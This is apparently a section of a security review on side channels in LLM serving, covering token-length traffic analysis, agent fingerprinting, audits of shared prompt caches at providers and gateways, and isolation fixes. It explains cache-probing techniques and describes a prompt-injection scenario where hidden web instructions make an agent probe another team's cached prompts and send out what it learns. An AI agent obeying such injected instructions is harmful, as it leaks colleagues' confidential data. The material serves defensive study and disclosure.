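Padding added by a model provider protects only the connection between the provider's server and whoever requested the answer. Many people use a chatbot from another company, whose server gets the answer from the provider's API and then streams it to the user's browser. If that server discards the padding and forwards one token at a time, an observer near the user can again see the length of every token.

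Zhang and colleagues, who also measured token groups in *NetEcho* (2025), looked for such gaps in seven common kinds of deployment. They found both padding and grouping on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. The companies' APIs relied on grouping, and popular software for building chatbots did not support padding.

They then added token lengths to the ten-topic test described in the previous section, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

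| Service | Protection | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o API | Tokens grouped, usually in pairs | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Test chatbot built on GPT-4o | Grouping on the API side only | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Test chatbot built on vLLM | Padding on the API side only | 91.6% | 89.6% |

The chatbot built on GPT-4o leaked more than the API behind it because it split the API's groups of tokens back into single tokens. The chatbot's developer would have to add padding separately, but could easily assume that OpenAI's padding covered the whole route.

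Zhang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad API traffic. OpenAI had added its padding two months before their paper appeared, so the GPT-4o API figures may not describe the service after that change. The problem with downstream chatbots would remain either way.

They also report recovering an average of about 70% of the information in a conversation, including the user's encrypted prompt. These prompts also came from structured medical and legal collections, and *SkillWatermark* notes that the approach relies on the specialized vocabulary of such fields. The result is evidence that predictable professional forms are at risk, but much weaker evidence about ordinary conversation.

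### Traffic from AI agents

An AI agent may search the web, run code or create an image before it answers, and each action has its own pattern of delays and data volumes. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 specialized agents. Their classifier, AgentPrint, identified the agent 87% of the time and the type of action 94% of the time. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, because an email-writing agent's traffic looks much like any other chatbot's when someone asks it a casual question.

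A person's choice of agents can also reveal their likely occupation. For simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, the researchers narrowed 12 occupational groups to the three most likely. The right group was among the three 74% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across all occupations, the figure fell to 59%. For 49 real people, it was 69%, based on their preferences among agents.

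Employers could use the same signals. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without approval, concludes from this research that agent behavior can in principle be learned from network traffic.

The September 2026 benchmark extended the work to teams of two to five agents sharing a task. The observer saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model and tried to identify which of ten tasks, such as fixing software or analyzing a contract, the team was working on. Accuracy was 85% to 86% using all the signals together, compared with 10% for guessing. Without size information, it was 54% to 59%, because the order and timing of the agents' calls to the model differ between tasks. With traffic from only one agent, it was 67% to 78%.

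Conditions in this benchmark favored the observer. All the agents used the same small Llama model on the researchers' own server, and the researchers recorded the traffic there, before internet delays could affect it. The observer also knew that every recording came from one of the ten tasks. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams whose members communicated directly, or the reverse.

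## Audits of commercial APIs and what providers changed

Researchers need their own accounts on a live service to find out which customers share a cache, because recorded network traffic does not show this. The laboratory experiments assumed a shared cache, so assessing the risk to actual customers requires testing live services and checking the rules that providers follow now.

### The Stanford audit of 2024

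In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested 17 providers, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to smaller companies that host open models. One account, acting as the victim, sent a long prompt. A second account, acting as the attacker, then sent a prompt with the same beginning and a different ending. The researchers compared the response times for the attacker's prompts with those for prompts that nobody had sent before. If a provider did not cache prompts, or did not share cached prompts between the two accounts, both sets of response times would follow the same distribution.

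The researchers compared the sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the cut-off that separates them best:

largest gap = the highest value, over all cut-offs, of (share of possible hits faster than the cut-off − share of misses faster than the cut-off)

If 60% of the possible hits but only 15% of the misses arrive within 400 milliseconds, the gap at that cut-off is 0.45. This gap equals the advantage of a timing test, so the audit's published p-values can be converted into advantages. The table lists the converted values for every model where the audit detected caching. Some providers also report their own processing time with each response, which removes network noise.

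| Provider and model | Widest sharing found | Advantage, customer's clock | Advantage, provider's reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | Not available | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77 | Not available |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.57 | Not available |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.43 | Not available |
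| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organization | 0.52 | Not available |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organization | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The audit found caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. Its reported advantages in telling cache hits from misses are slightly too high, because the test picks the best cut-off after seeing the data. The audit also counts some misses as hits, since a request could land on a server that did not hold the cached text.

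At OpenAI, the model that shared its cache among all customers was an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Companies use such models to make documents searchable. GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI chat model tested, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organization, as the providers' documentation said at the time. These two matches between documentation and measurements are good evidence that the audit worked. At Azure, too, only the embedding model shared a cache, and the audit detected no caching for GPT-4o mini.

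### What the audit did and did not establish

Gu and colleagues detected cache sharing without reading any real user's prompts. They used two accounts of their own and prompts made of random letters. The chance that two such prompts would share their first 15 tokens is below 1 in 10^25, so an accidental match with a stranger's text was practically impossible. The results show that a customer could, in principle, have checked whether someone else had recently sent a known text.

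Gu and colleagues also looked into recovering unknown prompts token by token, but could not carry out a practical attack. In preliminary experiments, they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. They did not rule out later success, especially with known templates. They judged the system-prompt attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* unlikely to threaten real services at the time, because it ran without internet delays and relied on clearing the cache between measurements.

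Even confirming a known text would have been hard on some of the seven services. The researchers had to send the victim's prompt many times to detect sharing for the two embedding models. They suspect that both services spread requests over several servers with separate caches. In one published series of 25 identical requests to OpenAI's embedding model, six came back in 32 to 39 milliseconds and the others took 76 to 280, which fits this explanation. If a customer submitted a confidential report only once, probably only one server would have cached it, and a single probe could easily have gone to another. At Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, one earlier request from the victim was enough to detect sharing.

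On those three services, cache hits were about equally easy to detect for prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens or more, but accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. Model size made no clear difference on Fireworks, the only service where the researchers varied it. *CacheSolidarity* found in the laboratory that hits were easier to detect on larger models. Live services may run their larger models on more or faster GPUs, which would reduce the effect.

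A negative result in this audit does not prove that a provider had no cache. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a result as positive only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, this required an observed advantage of at least 0.27. None of the negative results in the first round came close to this threshold, and the lowest p-value among them was 0.17. But the timing test missed DeepSeek's cache. Token counts in DeepSeek's responses confirmed cache hits, yet the response times of hits and misses did not differ detectably. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* did detect DeepSeek's cache by timing, using documents at least twice as long as the audit's 5,000-token prompts.

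Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a provider where the team detected no caching. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team used the same procedure for every provider.

### What the cache revealed about an embedding model

Caching also revealed information about OpenAI's model architecture. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind almost all chat models, the calculation for each token uses only the tokens before it, so the stored keys and values for the beginning of a prompt remain correct if the ending changes. In an encoder, the calculation also uses the tokens after it, so a new ending changes the results for the whole text and the stored ones can't be reused.

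Chat models are generally decoder-only, but embedding models can be encoder-only or decoder-only, and OpenAI had not disclosed which design text-embedding-3-small used. The audit found cache hits between prompts with the same beginning and different endings. The returned embedding changed with the ending, so the API was not simply returning stored embeddings for similar texts. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model is decoder-only, assuming that it is a Transformer.

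When Gu and colleagues sent the same text repeatedly, the fast responses usually contained an embedding that differed from the normal one by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 in each number. They suggest that OpenAI might have stored the keys and values at lower precision. Because cache hits changed the output, slowing down the responses would not have fully hidden them.

Anyone can exploit this architectural leak by comparing two requests from their own account, so separating customers' caches does not prevent it. Gu and colleagues leave providers to decide whether protecting this information is worth turning caching off.

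### Disclosure and changes

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their results to every provider where they had detected caching. They gave the providers 60 days before publication and then waited longer. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. The paper does not list the five, but it confirms that OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out in 2025.

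Fireworks has also changed its public service, which shared a cache among all customers at the time of the audit. According to Fireworks' *Prompt caching*, the service now keeps a separate cache for each account "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks".

The audit's largest tests of chat models used about 34 million tokens each and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at the time. A provider's customers could afford to repeat the audit, although they would need accounts in two organizations to test whether a cache is shared between them.

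### The current rules

Providers now describe their cache boundaries in public documents. The table summarizes the rules in documentation from 2026.

| Service | Who can share cached text | How long entries last | Does the response report cached tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization, within one processing region | Newer models: at least 30 minutes or 12 hours. Older models: typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours | Yes |
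| Anthropic | One workspace within an organization, or the whole organization on some cloud platforms | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, restarting with each use | Yes |
| Google Gemini | One account, apparently at the level of a project | Memory and durable storage, both on by default for supported models | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | One Azure subscription | Typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours | Yes |
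| Fireworks, public service | One account | Several minutes to several hours | The bill shows a discount |
| Fireworks, dedicated deployment | Everyone using the deployment | Several minutes to several hours | Yes |

The entry for Google's sharing boundary is the least certain. Sun and Xiao say that providers limit sharing to an organization, workspace or project, citing documentation from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together. The information on storage tiers comes from Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, which covers its platform for businesses.

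For Anthropic's models, which workspaces share a cache depends on where a customer buys access. Anthropic says that each workspace has its own cache on its API, on its platform on Amazon's cloud (AWS) and on Microsoft Foundry, but that all workspaces in an organization share a cache on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version. A company that relies on workspaces to keep two teams apart would therefore lose that separation by moving to Bedrock. On its page about Claude models, Google Cloud promises a separate cache for each cloud project, a stricter rule than the one Anthropic describes. Until the companies resolve the discrepancy, customers would be wise to plan for the looser rule.

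In describing its short-term, in-memory caching, Microsoft promises not to share caches between subscriptions. It does not repeat the promise for 24-hour caching, although nothing suggests that those caches are shared differently. The omission matters more now because Azure models newer than GPT-5.4 support only 24-hour caching.

OpenAI also promises that cache entries for its newer models will last at least 30 minutes by default, whereas short-term entries for older models typically expired after 5 to 10 minutes without use. The longer lifetime partly offsets the confidentiality gained from narrower sharing, because the smaller group of people who can probe an entry has more time to do so.

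Customers cannot always decline caching. Azure offers no way to turn it off. On OpenAI's newer models, a developer can avoid it by switching to manual caching and marking nothing for storage. Anthropic mostly caches only when a request enables it, but it stores the results of some built-in tools automatically.

Reported counts of cached tokens help customers check their bills. They would be even more useful to someone inside the cache-sharing boundary who wanted to find out whether a text had been used before, because they contain no timing noise. On OpenAI's newer models, the count reflects billing and does not guarantee that a request ran faster, so it could reveal earlier use of a text even when timing would not.

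### Cache salts and who has to set them

A company that runs vLLM on its own machines has to set its own limits on cache sharing. By default, requests to the same server can reuse each other's cached text, whoever sent them. Giving requests different cache salts prevents this, because they then have no cache keys in common.

Suppose two clinics send patient notes through the same application, which begins every prompt with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. If the application gives each clinic its own salt, neither clinic can get a cache hit on the other's notes. The clinics also can't share the cached instructions, so the server has to process and store them once for each clinic.

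vLLM cannot work out which clinic is behind a request. The software that calls it has to attach the salt, which usually means the application's own server after a user has logged in. If the user's browser could supply the salt, and the salt were just a customer number, a curious user could enter someone else's. The separation holds only if attackers cannot send requests with the victim's salt.

Some hosted services leave cache isolation to their customers. According to Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching*, the company's service reuses prompts automatically on supported models, and customers can set a salt when they need isolation. Fireworks offers a similar isolation key and recommends it for dedicated deployments that serve several tenants. It acknowledges that omitting the key leaves "a minor risk of a timing attack".

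Tinfoil, another hosting company, relies less on the developer to keep caches separate. Its software adds a secret to each eligible request, and the router combines the secret with the caller's verified identity, so knowing another customer's secret would not be enough to reach that customer's cache. Tinfoil warns that users whose requests carry the same identity and secret can still detect each other's cache hits.

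Sun and Xiao point out that vLLM, SGLang and Fireworks all allow cache separation down to a single request. At that level, no request can reuse another's cached work, so the provider loses the savings from caching.

### Tests of whether customers can detect each other's load

Separate caches stop a customer from getting a hit on another customer's text, but customers may still share machines. Sun and Xiao had shown in the laboratory that requests waiting behind a hit finish earlier. In *Isonomy* (November 2026), they tested whether requests on commercial services affect one another at all.

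The test does not need a shared cache. One request carried either a very long prompt or a short one of 64 tokens, and the test checked whether the timing of other short requests sent around it revealed which. The long prompt adds more work than the cache hits under study would save, so if its effect on other requests is undetectable, the effect of a hit should be too. As a control, the test measured the time to first token of the request carrying the prompt, to confirm that the extra work visibly delayed that request.

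Sun and Xiao tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their long prompts had about 131,000 tokens for Claude and about 98,000 for the other two models.

| Service | Trials | Delay to the long request itself | Advantage from the request's own time | Advantage from another request's time | 95% upper bound for another request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3,000 | 1,405 ms | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
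| OpenAI | 400 | 381 ms | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 384 | 759 ms | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The long prompt was easy to detect from its own response time but could not be detected from other customers' response times. All three upper bounds lie within what measurement noise alone would produce. The largest is 0.037. If a cache hit is no easier to notice than the long prompt, hits and misses could each differ from an idle service by up to 0.037, so another customer's advantage in detecting a hit is at most 0.074.

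The most likely explanation is that the other requests usually ran on other machines or waited in other queues. Sun and Xiao estimate that the long prompt delayed at most 2% to 4% of the other requests by as much as it delayed its own request, but this estimate depends on assumptions they could not verify for these services. In their laboratory attack, by contrast, the attacker's requests waited on the same server as the probe.

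The high advantages in the control also show how much customers depend on separate caches. A customer's own response time clearly reveals whether the service has already processed a very long prompt, so if Anthropic or Google shared caches between organizations, a hit on a text of that length would be easy to detect. Hits on shorter texts would be harder to detect. With 16,000 tokens, the advantage from the request's own time fell to 0.49 on Anthropic, 0.43 on Gemini and 0.12 on OpenAI.

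### What the load tests cover

Sun and Xiao sent the observing requests from the same account, from other workspaces or projects and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, from other organizations. Some requests followed the long prompt within milliseconds, while others, on Anthropic's service only, were spread over a longer period. No arrangement showed an effect beyond noise, but the strength of the evidence varies.

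The bounds were looser for comparisons using only requests from a different organization, at 0.065 for Anthropic and 0.074 for OpenAI, because these had fewer trials. The evidence is also weaker for the case most like a real cache attack, in which the router deliberately sends requests with the same beginning to a machine that has that beginning cached. To imitate this, Sun and Xiao gave all the requests a shared cached prefix of their own. With fewer than 200 trials per service, the upper bounds were 0.070 for Gemini, 0.088 for Anthropic and 0.138 for OpenAI. Doubling OpenAI's figure gives a limit of 0.276 for detecting a hit, which is high enough to allow a useful attack. The data show no sign of one, but they rule it out less firmly than the headline figures suggest.

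An observer could also combine all 16 requests sent just after the long prompt. The upper bounds then reached 0.168 in the first runs. They were at most 0.064 in larger repeated runs, although the long prompts sent to OpenAI and Gemini in those runs had only about 16,000 tokens. On OpenAI, a prompt of that length had little visible effect on its own response time, so the repeated run was a weak test of that service.

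The tests covered one inexpensive model per provider and measured only the time to first token. They do not show whether other customers' work affects how quickly later tokens arrive, or how a service behaves under other loads. Smaller providers may have fewer machines, and on a dedicated deployment all of a company's users might share a single machine. Both situations are closer to the laboratory setting than a large public API is.

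The load tests also did not check whether the documented cache boundaries hold. Sun and Xiao sent random text from their own accounts and did not try to create cache hits between accounts. A provider could pass this test while sharing a cache among all its customers, in which case the direct probes would work.

### Sharing inside one account

Limiting cache sharing to one organization is enough only if everyone in it may know what the others send. Gu and colleagues considered this a slight risk in 2024 because the owner of an organization decides who joins, but they give the example of a chief executive whose prompts contain business data that other employees should not see. A company could put people who should not see each other's prompts in separate organizations, if it knows how its provider shares the cache.

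Anthropic's workspaces offer a lighter way to separate teams, such as sales and legal. Developers need explicit access to each workspace, but an organization's administrators can access all of them.

Workspaces are less practical for an application with thousands of users who share one provider account. OpenAI's separate cache keys suit that case better, although OpenAI presents them mainly as a way to track cached tokens separately. The keys also prevent requests with different keys from reusing each other's cached tokens, which is essential because separate tracking alone would not hide a faster response.

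Developers might not give each customer a separate cache key because doing so can cost more. For most of OpenAI's newer models, storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it costs 0.1 times. Suppose an application has 1,000 customers, each of whom sends ten requests that begin with the same instructions while the entries are still in the cache. Processing the instructions costs about as much as it would for 1,001 uncached requests if the customers share one cache, and for 2,150 if they have separate keys. If each customer sends only one request, separate keys make the instructions about 12 times as expensive. The extra cost is much smaller for long conversations, where most of the reusable text belongs to one user.

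AI agents weaken the assumption of trust further, because they send requests that no person reviews. Sun and Xiao consider a prompt injection attack, in which an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions. The instructions could make the agent probe for other requests in the same account and send what it learns over the network. For example, a company's support agent might check whether the legal department had recently submitted a particular merger agreement. The attacker would still need the document's exact opening and an unexpired cache entry. Sun and Xiao did not test this attack with an agent.

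A stolen API key creates a similar risk. Its owner expects the thief to run up charges, but the thief could also test which texts the owner's applications have been sending. Sun and Xiao argue that permission to send and pay for requests should not include permission to learn about other people's requests.

They measured the effect of account isolation on their own two-server vLLM cluster, using cache hits of 7,168 tokens. When the attacker and victim had different accounts, timing revealed nothing beyond noise. When they shared an account, the upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.263, close to the 0.285 measured with no isolation. The cluster was busy during these measurements, and queueing hides much of the timing difference between hits and misses. The reported token counts revealed far more. They showed cached text for 1,666 of the 1,701 same-account probes that should have found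 it (98%), and for none of the probes from another account.

Resellers put many unrelated customers in this position, though those customers never chose to trust one another.

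## Audits of gateways and resellers

A gateway gives each customer a separate key and bill, but the model provider may treat all of the gateway's customers as one organization, so they can share a cache.

### How two strangers come to share a cache

Suppose Alice sells a legal research assistant that begins every prompt with 3,000 tokens of confidential instructions. Bob, a competitor, finds a text online that someone claims is a copy of them. OpenAI keeps each organization's cache separate, but Alice and Bob both buy access through a gateway that forwards their requests from its own OpenAI organization, so Bob's requests can get cache hits on Alice's instructions. When Bob sends the text, the response reports nearly 3,000 cached tokens, so he knows that the copy is accurate and that somebody has used it recently.

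OpenAI has kept its promise, since it dealt with only one organization. The gateway need not have stored or read any prompts either. It identified Alice and Bob as different customers but did not pass that information to the cache.

Bob's cache hit shows only that some customer of the gateway sent the text, not that Alice did. This reveals more when the gateway has five customers than when it has millions.

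Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) named the problem and traced its causes in *KeyPooling*. Sun and Xiao, two of the six authors, later wrote *Where the Savings Go*. *KeyPooling* argues that minimum prompt lengths offer little protection, because the software people use to work with models often puts long public instructions before the user's private request. The researchers examined 17 public sets of instructions for the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained more than 1,024 tokens that stay the same on every run, enough to reach OpenAI's minimum before any private text begins.

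### CacheProbe's tests of OpenRouter

OpenRouter, one of the largest gateways, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. By default, it pays the model providers through its own accounts. Customers can instead supply their own provider keys, an option called "bring your own key".

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) compared both options with direct access to the providers in November and December 2025. It used Gu and colleagues' two-account method but checked reported cached-token counts as well as response times. Each set-up had 250 pairs of measurements, with one model per provider.

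| Provider and model | Different accounts, direct access | Different OpenRouter accounts, default credentials | Different OpenRouter accounts, own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No sharing detected | A hit in every response that reported a count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks, Qwen3-8B | No sharing detected | Timing advantage of about 0.36 | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No sharing detected | A hit in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

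The Fireworks figure was converted from the published p-value. The same conversion gives 0.34 when a single OpenRouter account sent both prompts, so using different accounts provided no visible protection.

The result for OpenAI is much weaker. Only 12 of 250 requests (4.8%) hit the cache, while Fahey's rule for detecting sharing from token counts requires hits in more than half. But the prompts were random, so even 12 hits show that the two accounts sometimes shared a cache. When the same OpenRouter account sent both prompts, more than half of the requests hit the cache. Something on the route therefore kept different accounts apart most of the time, but the experiment doesn't show what.

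The paper's text says that the direct timing comparisons between accounts all gave p-values of 0.13 or higher, but the one for Groq was 0.0083. That is still far above the threshold of 1 in 100 million, and Groq's token counts showed no sharing between accounts, so the finding of isolation probably stands.

Fahey concludes that OpenRouter's shared credentials caused the cache sharing. The comparison is suggestive, but Sun and colleagues point out that switching to a customer's own key can also change the servers, scheduling and routing. They repeated the comparison on one OpenRouter route and found sharing in all five trials with the default credentials and in none of the five with separate customer keys. This rules out that the provider on that route was sharing one cache among all its customers.

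Fahey also warns that OpenRouter customers could reconstruct each other's prompts token by token, and cites Gu and colleagues for the technique. Gu and colleagues could not carry out such an attack in practice, and CacheProbe tested only whether a known text was in the cache.

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation but received no response. The paper appeared at a security workshop in May 2026.

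### Why token counts and bills leak more than timing

Reported token counts can be a much more reliable sign of cache hits than response times. When one account called Groq directly, the first token took an average of 0.77 seconds on cache hits and 0.46 seconds on misses. An auditor relying on these averages would have mistaken the hits for misses, but the token counts identified them correctly.

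Sun and colleagues relied on token counts for the same reason. They also went back over 380 response times from their tests, which distinguished hits from misses barely better than chance (a score of 0.518, where guessing gives 0.5). But they had not recorded the time to first token, so we can't tell from their data how well a proper timing attack would work through a gateway. The Fireworks result, which came from timing alone, shows that such an attack can sometimes succeed.

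Cached-token counts are not always zero for new prompts. On one production route to a Grok model, a prompt that nobody had sent before still showed 163 cached tokens out of 770. An exact repeat of another prompt showed 768 out of 769, so the nonzero count for new text did not hide the difference between new and repeated prompts.

Even if responses omitted the count of cached tokens, a customer whose gateway passes on the cache discount could detect a cache hit from the change in their account balance. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given in the first section, 10,000 input tokens cost 8 cents at the normal rate and 0.2 cents from the cache.

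Rounding token counts mainly hinders someone trying to discover one more token of an unknown text, because most correct guesses no longer change the reported count. But if a provider rounds down to multiples of 128, Bob's hit on 3,000 tokens appears as 2,944, which is just as revealing.

To isolate customers completely, a gateway would have to ensure that nothing a customer can observe depends on what other customers sent. Sun and colleagues treat timing, token counts, balances, error messages, rate limits and the choice of route as observable.

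### Where gateways lose the customer's identity

The researchers found 29 open-source gateways and relays, studied the code of six and ran five: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. All five could distinguish between customers, but by default none used the customer's identity to choose a provider credential.

Sun and colleagues then connected two customer accounts through one shared credential on each gateway, using real OpenAI and Anthropic models. The second customer's requests could read from the first customer's cache in all ten combinations of gateway and provider. The responses showed 1,408 cached tokens for OpenAI and between 1,066 and 1,074 for Anthropic. The researchers controlled both accounts and used random prompts.

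Buying more credentials does not fix this by itself. Three of the five gateways choose a credential separately for each request, so extra credentials spread each customer's text over more caches. Operators can configure all five gateways to give a customer an exclusive credential, but they also have to stop failed requests from falling back on a shared one.

Cache sharing between customers can vary even within one product. In Sub2API, the code that handles Grok models gave each customer a separate cache identity, but the general OpenAI code did not, so customers using that code shared a cache.

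Some gateways forward requests to other gateways, which can also lose the customer's identity. In one test, the first gateway labeled the two customers separately, but the second replaced both labels with its own, and the customers shared a cache again. When the second gateway kept the original labels, they no longer did. Each arrangement had only one trial with a real model, although further tests on a local server confirmed that the gateways forwarded the labels as expected.

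Sharing also depends on how the provider's cache works. Google's automatic cache showed no sharing between customers in any valid test. Google also offers a cache that customers create explicitly, but four of the five gateways rejected requests to create one.

### OpenRouter's most popular closed models

To see how widespread the problem was, Sun and colleagues took the closed chat models from OpenRouter's daily rankings for the week ending August 1, 2026. The list had 28 model labels, the names under which OpenRouter offers models. They fixed it before seeing any cache results.

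| Result | Labels |
|---|---|
| One account read another's cached text on at least one route | 12 |
| No sharing on the tested route | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested with the final method | 4 |

The 12 labels accounted for 33.7% of the tokens processed by the 28 models, or 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These percentages measure how popular the affected models are, not how much traffic was exposed, because OpenRouter may serve one model through several routes and the researchers counted a label if any one route leaked. They also used only one pair of accounts. A different pair might have been assigned different provider credentials and produced different results.

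Even so, the sharing extended beyond a few obscure models. Of the 13 labels with a clear result, 12 showed it, although another 11 were inconclusive.

Evidence from other gateways is more limited. Sun and colleagues found four commercial services running NewAPI or Sub2API on which they could open two accounts. Three showed sharing, but on the two Sub2API services it appeared in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid trials. The fourth kept the accounts separate in one direction and gave an inconclusive result in the other. Two more services, whose software they could not identify, shared in both directions. The researchers do not name any of these services because disclosure to the operators was still in progress.

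### Recovering a planted target

In one controlled experiment, the researchers also recovered text that the attacker did not already have. An account acting as the victim sent a passage followed by eight secret words. The attacker knew the passage and that each secret word was one of four listed words, which left 4⁸, or 65,536, possible sequences (16 bits of information).

The attacker used an ordinary commercial gateway to a Grok model and correctly identified all eight words from the reported token counts. When the researchers repeated the attack without the victim's text in the cache, the signal disappeared, so the attacker's own requests had not created it. The experiment took 258 requests, including the controls.

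The result shows that reconstruction through a live gateway is possible, which earlier work had shown only in the laboratory. It is also far from reading an unknown prompt. Sun and colleagues found "no stable production setting for general extraction of arbitrary content", and several conditions explain why:

- The service has to report counts precisely enough to reveal one extra token. Of 11 Grok labels tested on one gateway, only one did so consistently, and two rounded to blocks of 128 tokens.
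- Every request has to reach a server that still holds the victim's text. In two attempts with eight possible words per position instead of four, one request missed the cache, and the researchers' rules required them to stop.
- The attacker has to separate the victim's text from text that earlier guesses left in the cache. On another commercial route, known text produced hits in both directions, but this separation failed.
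- The correct word has to be among the candidates, and longer lists quickly become expensive. With 2,048 candidates per position, the same controlled procedure would need 98,370 requests for eight words.

An attacker willing to accept more mistakes could skip some controls and send fewer requests. But the controls mattered. The researchers reexamined three earlier successes and could not rule out, in any of them, that the signal came from the attacker's own cache entries.

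### What customers, gateways and providers can each do

Fahey describes a gap in responsibility that can leave customers exposed even when providers and gateways both behave reasonably. Providers assume that the users of an account trust one another, while gateways may not know how providers share cached text.

Customers can avoid the gateway's shared account by supplying their own provider keys or calling the provider directly. Both audits found no sharing between customers who used their own keys. Customers who do this have to manage an account with each provider and may lose the gateway's prices.

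Gateways can put customers in separate provider accounts, but they cannot get enough accounts to give every customer its own. OpenAI does not let customers create additional API organizations themselves, and Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organization. Even a carefully run gateway with 1,000 customers and one Anthropic organization would have to put an average of ten customers in each workspace.

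Some gateways resell access from consumer subscriptions, which don't offer workspaces. These gateways control no setting that can separate customers who share a subscription. OpenAI's terms prohibit reselling accounts or seats, and Anthropic's restrict resale without approval.

Providers could solve the shortage by letting gateways create any number of separate caches within one account. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept an isolation key from whichever party knows which data belongs to which customer. Here the gateway would supply the key, and the provider would have to enforce it.

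### An identity that survives every hop

*KeyPooling* sets out what this would require. The gateway computes a label from the customer's verified identity and a secret that customers do not know. Every later stage, including retries, backup providers and other gateways, has to preserve the label. The provider has to use the label both when storing text and when looking it up. If any stage cannot guarantee this, the request should fail instead of continuing with a shared identity.

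As with cache salts, customers must not be able to choose the label themselves. When Sun and colleagues let two customers send the same label, the customers shared a cache again wherever the label affected it. LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the label, so customers who chose different labels still shared a cache.

The researchers built a version for NewAPI and tested it with OpenAI. Without the gateway's label, the second customer got a cache hit in all three trials. With the label, the second customer got no hits, while the first could still reuse cached text in all three trials. The test was very small and covered only one gateway and one provider.

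It also relied on OpenAI's cache key. Fahey, as well as Sun and colleagues, describes the key as a way to influence routing, with no security guarantee. But OpenAI's current guidance, covered in the previous section, describes a separation between keys. If OpenAI enforces that separation everywhere, a gateway can already isolate its customers on OpenAI without opening more accounts. Neither audit tested the keys as a security boundary.

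Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of separating customers' caches by replaying 5,713 requests from public chat conversations, with a coding agent's instructions added at the beginning. Giving each customer an entirely separate cache cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing one, mostly because each cache had to store its own copy of the same instructions.

Their cheaper design lets customers share only public instructions that the gateway operator has checked, and applies the customer's label before the first private token. The estimated cost was 1.7% to 2.5% higher than with a fully shared cache, and customers could not see any cached tokens from each other's private text. The boundary between shared and private text has to line up with the blocks in which the provider counts tokens, or a few private tokens could end up in the shared part.

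That estimate is calculated from token prices rather than measured on a running service. It assumes cache prices in the same proportions as for most of OpenAI's newer models, and it leaves out the cost of requests that fail because the label cannot be preserved. It also depends on the operator never marking private text as public, which includes user-specific instructions, retrieved documents and tool output.

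The effect of separating caches also depends on the mix of traffic. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), just under 90% of the tokens that AI agents used on its platform in September 2026 were cached prompt tokens, up from about 60% in January. Separate caches would not eliminate this reuse, because agents resend their own growing history at every step and a customer's label still lets that customer reuse it. Full separation might therefore reduce reuse less in long agent sessions than the replayed chats suggest.

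None of these labels protects customers from the gateway itself. Tinfoil (2026) gives the example of a service that separates caches by API key. Other customers do not know Alice's key, but the operator needs it to bill her and could also use it to probe her cache. Tinfoil's design therefore adds a secret.

### What has changed since the audits

OpenRouter's default routes still allowed some sharing when Sun and colleagues tested the August 2026 list, more than eight months after Fahey's first report. Customers have few ways other than such tests to find out whether a gateway has fixed the problem. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes gateways' routing, caching and billing policies as largely undisclosed.

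OpenRouter did act on a different privacy problem in November 2026. Researchers at the security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts containing fake credentials to widely used AI services and watched for attempts to use the credentials. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), they found signs that at least three providers were leaking customers' data. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew 125 model endpoints from its zero-data-retention option, under which providers do not routinely keep prompts after processing them.

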